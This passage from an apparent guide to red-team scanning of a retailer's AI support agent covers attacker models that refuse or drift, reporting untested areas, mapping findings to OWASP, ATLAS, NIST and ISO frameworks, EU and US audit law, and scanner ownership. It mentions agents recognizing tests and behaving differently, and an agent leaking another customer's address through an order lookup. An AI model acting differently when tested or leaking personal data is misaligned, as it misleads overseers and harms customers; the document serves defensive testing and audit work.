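How often test recognition affects routine scans of business applications seems to be unknown. The retailer can make its tests harder to recognize by using realistic names and amounts and by placing attacks among ordinary requests. It can also compare the agent's answers to harmless questions in the scan with its answers to similar questions from real customers. If the agent asks for confirmation in 90% of test chats but 50% of live ones, something differs between the two settings, but the comparison can't show that test recognition is the cause.

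### Attackers that refuse or lose track

The attacker model may also refuse. In preliminary runs for *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. If an attacker model refuses 85 of 100 requests and three of the 15 attacks it writes succeed, the success rate is 3% of all requests but 20% of the attacks that reached the target.

Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacker model to avoid refusals, but it still refused three times, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini therefore faced slightly fewer attacks than the other two models. The scanner should log such refusals separately and try another attacker model.

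The refusals that Dheekonda described to Help Net Security leave gaps on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, so a scan may cover some of the most harmful subjects least. His team's evaluations covering those weapons and child safety were still in progress.

An attacker can also stop attacking without refusing. In early 30-turn runs, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to abandon its goal and copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns. In turns 20 to 30, it thanked the target for its thoughtful insights. A report that counted these as 30-turn attacks would have overstated the test's coverage of long conversations. Someone should read a sample of the attacker's later messages to check that they are still attacks.

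### Reporting untested areas as findings

The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to set minimum coverage before they start. They should state which parts of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. It then treats any gap as a finding to report. For the retailer, part of such a report might look like this:

| Untested area | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Injection by email | The scanner has no adapter for the mailbox | Build one before the agent reads customers' email |
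| Conversations in Arabic | The scanner doesn't offer Arabic | Have an Arabic speaker translate and run the best attacks |
| Requests about self-harm | The attacker model refused to write them | Use another attacker model or human testers |
| Hand-over between the two models | The scan tested each model separately | Scan the complete hybrid agent |

The main argument for listing what a scan did not test is that readers can otherwise mistake an untested route for one that passed. If the report lists no failures from attacks sent by email, a manager may let the agent read the mailbox without knowing that nobody tested it. Listing the gap gives someone a reason to test that route or keep it switched off. It also removes an incentive to run narrow scans, which usually report fewer failures because they try fewer kinds of attack.

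The retailer's last scan left at least 8,576 combinations untested, and a report that listed them all would make the weaknesses the scan found hard to spot. The retailer can instead list the values it never tested in each dimension, then add the untested combinations that could move money or expose personal data.

An untested route may be safe, so the report can give it a separate status from vulnerabilities and leave it out of the attack success rate. The report should also separate areas that nobody tested from those where the test failed to run, because a missing adapter and a broken one need different fixes.

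## What can a scan prove to an auditor or regulator?

A scan can prove that a particular system failed a particular test on a particular date. If the retailer's agent shows one test customer another's address, and the log contains the message, the order lookup and the reply, an auditor can check every step. A clean scan shows only that someone ran certain tests and the judge found no failures, whereas laws on AI and personal data also cover how the organisation behaves.

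### How platforms map findings to frameworks

Scanner developers label each attack or detector with the related headings from one or more frameworks. When an attack succeeds, the platform uses these labels to list the finding under each heading. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check that results map to a framework their auditors know. This automatic mapping saves staff time but adds no evidence, even when one finding appears under several headings.

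The frameworks also differ in kind, and a dashboard that shows them side by side can hide this:

| Kind | Example | What it contains | Who decides whether you meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | OWASP's Top 10 lists for language-model and agentic applications | Risks that practitioners consider most important | Nobody, as it is not a set of requirements |
| Attack catalogue | ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE | Methods that attackers use against AI systems | Nobody |
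| Voluntary guidance | The AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile, from the US standards agency NIST | Recommended ways to manage risk | The organisation itself |
| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for how an organisation manages AI | A certification body |
| Binding law | The EU AI Act | Duties and penalties | Regulators and courts |

Suppose a platform reports that the retailer is "92% compliant with ISO/IEC 42001". If this means the agent passed 92 of the 100 tests labelled with the standard, the figure leaves out every requirement that has no test, such as regular management reviews. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified retailer can still run an agent that leaks addresses.

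An auditor needs to know whether a "pass" means that the attack failed or that the operator accepted the risk. Under the OWASP AI Exchange's procedure, a test fails only if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. If an attack works but sets off an alert and staff respond quickly enough, the operator may accept the risk and pass the test.

### Mapping one leaked address

In this example, a test customer asks about a parcel and gives another customer's order number. The agent looks up the order and replies with that customer's address, which is a canary. Staff replay the conversation 20 times, and the agent discloses the address in six of the replays.

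In OWASP's list for language-model applications, the finding belongs under sensitive information disclosure. The list for agentic applications has one entry for misuse of tools and another for abuse of identity and privileges, and the right one depends on the cause. If the lookup tool accepts any order number from anybody, the developers of the order system have to add the missing permission check.

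ATLAS includes a technique for getting a language model to leak data, and it applies if the tester wrote the message as an attack. If an ordinary customer had mistyped one digit, there would be no attacker and so no technique to record, although the other customer's address would be just as exposed.

NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The test belongs under measure, which includes examining privacy risks, and the decision about a fix belongs under manage. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the leak is a nonconformity if it breaks a requirement that the retailer's management system must meet. The retailer then has to correct the problem, look for its cause and check that the correction worked. An auditor would examine that process more closely than the figure of six in 20.

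The binding duties come mainly from data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the retailer must protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. It must also test its security measures regularly where appropriate, so the scan is some evidence that it meets that duty.

The finding alone doesn't establish a violation. A lawyer would need at least these facts:

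- **Whether the data was real.** A canary belongs to nobody, so its disclosure exposes a weakness but isn't a breach of personal data.
- **Whether customers were affected.** Staff have to search the live logs for lookups where the order didn't belong to the person asking.
- **When the retailer found out.** If real data leaked, the retailer generally has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely.
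- **Who could be harmed, and how badly.** An address may put someone who is hiding from a violent partner in danger. If the risk is high, the retailer generally has to tell the people affected too.
- **Who was responsible for what.** The contracts with the cloud provider and the agent's developer show who processed the data and on whose instructions.
- **Where the customers live.** Other countries and US states have their own rules on breaches.

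Most of these questions would remain even if the same scan had found no leak. A clean result only puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the kinds of attack the scan sent, and data protection law sets no failure rate below which security automatically counts as appropriate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protection must cover poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause model errors, and attacks on confidentiality.

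The article sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't mention red teaming. It leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Article 9, on risk management, requires testing against metrics and thresholds that are defined beforehand and suit the system's purpose. A provider that chose its threshold after seeing the scan results would therefore have weak evidence, even if the score was good.

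The support agent is probably not high-risk, because handling orders and refunds isn't among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. If the retailer adapted it to screen job applicants, it probably would be high-risk. The provider is mainly responsible for meeting Article 15. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A retailer that builds its own screening agent can be both provider and user.

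The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed these duties. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same dates and notes a grace period for some existing systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes companies' heavier-than-expected burden to delays in technical standards and in arrangements for assessing conformity. A scanner vendor that advertised "Article 15 compliance" before those standards existed would have had to choose its own test for it.

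Article 55 requires adversarial testing, but only from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The retailer doesn't become such a provider by calling a cloud model, and the provider's tests can't cover the retailer's order lookup.

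*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both articles. Until standards and court decisions settle what "appropriate" means, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions from the same scan.

Other parts of the Act are easier to test. For example, a provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Omnibus didn't defer this duty, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A scanner could open 100 chats and look for a notice, but it would have to check the web page as well as the replies, since the notice might be in a banner.

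The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. According to AKOS, the bans apply from 2 December 2026. They also cover systems not built for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. If the retailer offered a tool that shows customers wearing its clothes, repeatable test results on whether users can get around its filter would be relevant. The retailer would need legal advice before any test, because for child sexual abuse material the European Union regulation mentions red teaming as a possible exception only where national law allows it.

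### Illinois and California

Two US states have passed laws on AI audits, but neither requires the retailer to scan its agent.

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

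The act covers risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One leaked address is far outside its scope. The audit covers the developer's compliance and internal controls, so an auditor could complete it without prompting the model. Scan records would become important if the developer had committed in its framework to adversarial tests before each release, because the auditor would have to check that the tests took place. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

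California's AB 1405 regulates auditors rather than developers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and that from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. As of 9 November 2026, CalMatters listed the version enacted on 9 September as the latest. CIO Dive reports that a companion measure, SB 813, establishes how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law.

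A covered audit assesses controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law, and an auditor is someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party. The retailer's scan of its own agent therefore seems to fall outside the law. A scan that a vendor sells as a search for weaknesses probably does too. But a vendor that sells the same scan as an assessment of whether the retailer's controls satisfy a California law may need to register, and the two products could be hard to tell apart. Registration would not show that the vendor's tests are any good, and the registry must include a statement that it isn't an endorsement.

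| Law | Who has the duty | Testing or audit duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented adversarial testing | 2 August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit | 1 January 2028 |
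| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Registration and standards for audits | 1 January 2029 |

The state dates could still change. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers.

### Duties that prompts cannot test

A scanner can ask the retailer's agent whether the company keeps proper records, and the agent may well say yes. That reply is text from a model with no knowledge of the company's archive. An auditor needs other evidence for duties like these:

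| Duty | What a scan might show | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record keeping | That the agent produced a log during the test | Retention settings, and an old record that staff can retrieve on request |
| Lawful basis for using data | That the agent has access to certain data | The purpose, privacy notice and legal assessment for each use |
| Human oversight | That the agent asks for approval before a large refund | Proof that the approver has the time, training and authority to refuse |
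| Incident reporting | That an attack set off an alert | Past incidents with times, and a rehearsal of who tells the regulator |

Some of these duties can be tested with people. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests checking whether urgent wording, confusing requests or tiredness from too many approvals can lead a human reviewer to approve a harmful action. The retailer could slip ten improper refunds into a normal day's queue and count how many its staff approve, which would reveal more about oversight than sending the agent 10,000 prompts.

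A checklist has a similar weakness to a scan. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the article into yes-or-no questions, including whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness test reports. This helps find missing documents, but a retailer whose reports describe 300 failures could still answer yes.

### Who owns the scanners

Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, so a company that sells models owns a tool that customers use to test its models and those of its competitors. Agent Security Index, which draws on company announcements and other public records, lists several other deals as of 9 November 2026. The security company Zscaler announced it was acquiring SPLX in November 2025, and the software company Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. The security company CrowdStrike signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode on 3 November 2026, but the deal had not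 closed. The two best-known free scanners also belong to companies with a stake in the results, since NVIDIA sells AI hardware and Microsoft hosts models.

An owner could influence a scanner without falsifying any result. The owner might be slow to add attacks that work well on its own models, or choose a default judge that is lenient towards the way those models refuse. Its staff might also see which weaknesses customers find in competitors' products. The index contains no evidence that any of this has happened, but a buyer couldn't easily detect it from a score.

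A model developer gains when its own models look safe, but a testing company can have the opposite incentive. Gray Swan and Adversa AI each sell both attack testing and protection for live systems, and a company that sells filters benefits if a scan looks alarming.

Anyone can inspect and rerun an open-source scanner, which is the best reply to these concerns. The licences for Promptfoo and PyRIT (MIT) and garak (Apache 2.0) let outsiders read, change and redistribute the code. Outside checks have already found problems. *When Scanners Lie*, a paper from Fujitsu, rescored garak's results with another judge and found large disagreements. An auditor worried about Promptfoo's new owner could run the last pre-acquisition release alongside the current one and compare the attacks, judges and scores.

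This reply is convincing for tests whose prompts and judge are public, provided somebody actually checks them. It is weaker for attacks that a vendor writes on its own servers. Reading the code also can't reveal attacks that the developers chose to leave out. A retailer choosing between an OpenAI model and a competitor's should use at least two scanners with different owners, and have people who work for neither developer label a sample of the models' responses.

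The new state laws set stricter rules for auditor independence than the market does. California will bar registered auditors from evaluating their own work, including any control they designed or operated for the customer. A vendor that runs the retailer's filter would then probably be unable to sell the retailer a covered audit of that filter. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed act, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. Neither state's rules remove the conflict of interest created when the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor.

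### A report that an auditor can check

No law discussed here specifies what the retailer's scan report must contain, but the audit rules are a good model. California's law requires the auditor to state the scope, results, evidence and limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any access the auditor lacked. The Illinois bill adds the methodology, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting how to reproduce each finding and how often it recurred.

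For the leaked address, the report might contain:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The hybrid support agent, order questions in the chat window, 4 to 6 May |
| Configuration | Same versions, prompts, tools and permissions as the live agent, but with invented customers |
| Steps to reproduce | Full messages, both test accounts and the order number |
| Result | Address disclosed in 6 of 20 replays |
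| Judge | Exact search for the canary, then a staff check of the lookup log |
| Framework labels | Each framework's version, the heading and the reason for choosing it |
| Decision | Risk not accepted, with the name of the manager who decided |
| Fix and retest | Lookup tool now rejects other customers' order numbers, including in direct calls; no leaks in 20 replays |
| Limitations | No tests by email or in Arabic, and no access to the cloud provider's logs |
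| Independence | The tester's employer and its owner, what else it sells the retailer, and how the retailer pays it |
| Signature | Name of the person responsible, and the date |

The auditor should be able to trace any number in the summary to the original replies. If the report lists six failed replays out of 20, the log must contain all 20. The retailer can calculate a checksum of the log when the scan ends and give it to the auditor, who can then tell whether anyone has edited the file since.

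Not everyone should receive the full record, because it contains attacks that may still work. The Illinois bill deals with a similar problem by giving the auditor unredacted material under security rules, while the public gets a summary and a redacted report. The retailer could give its auditor the full log and send customers a version that omits the attack text and notes what was removed and why.

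Keeping the evidence can conflict with protecting personal data. California's registered auditors will have to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. The retailer would need a legal reason to keep real customers' addresses that long, but it can keep a log of invented ones.
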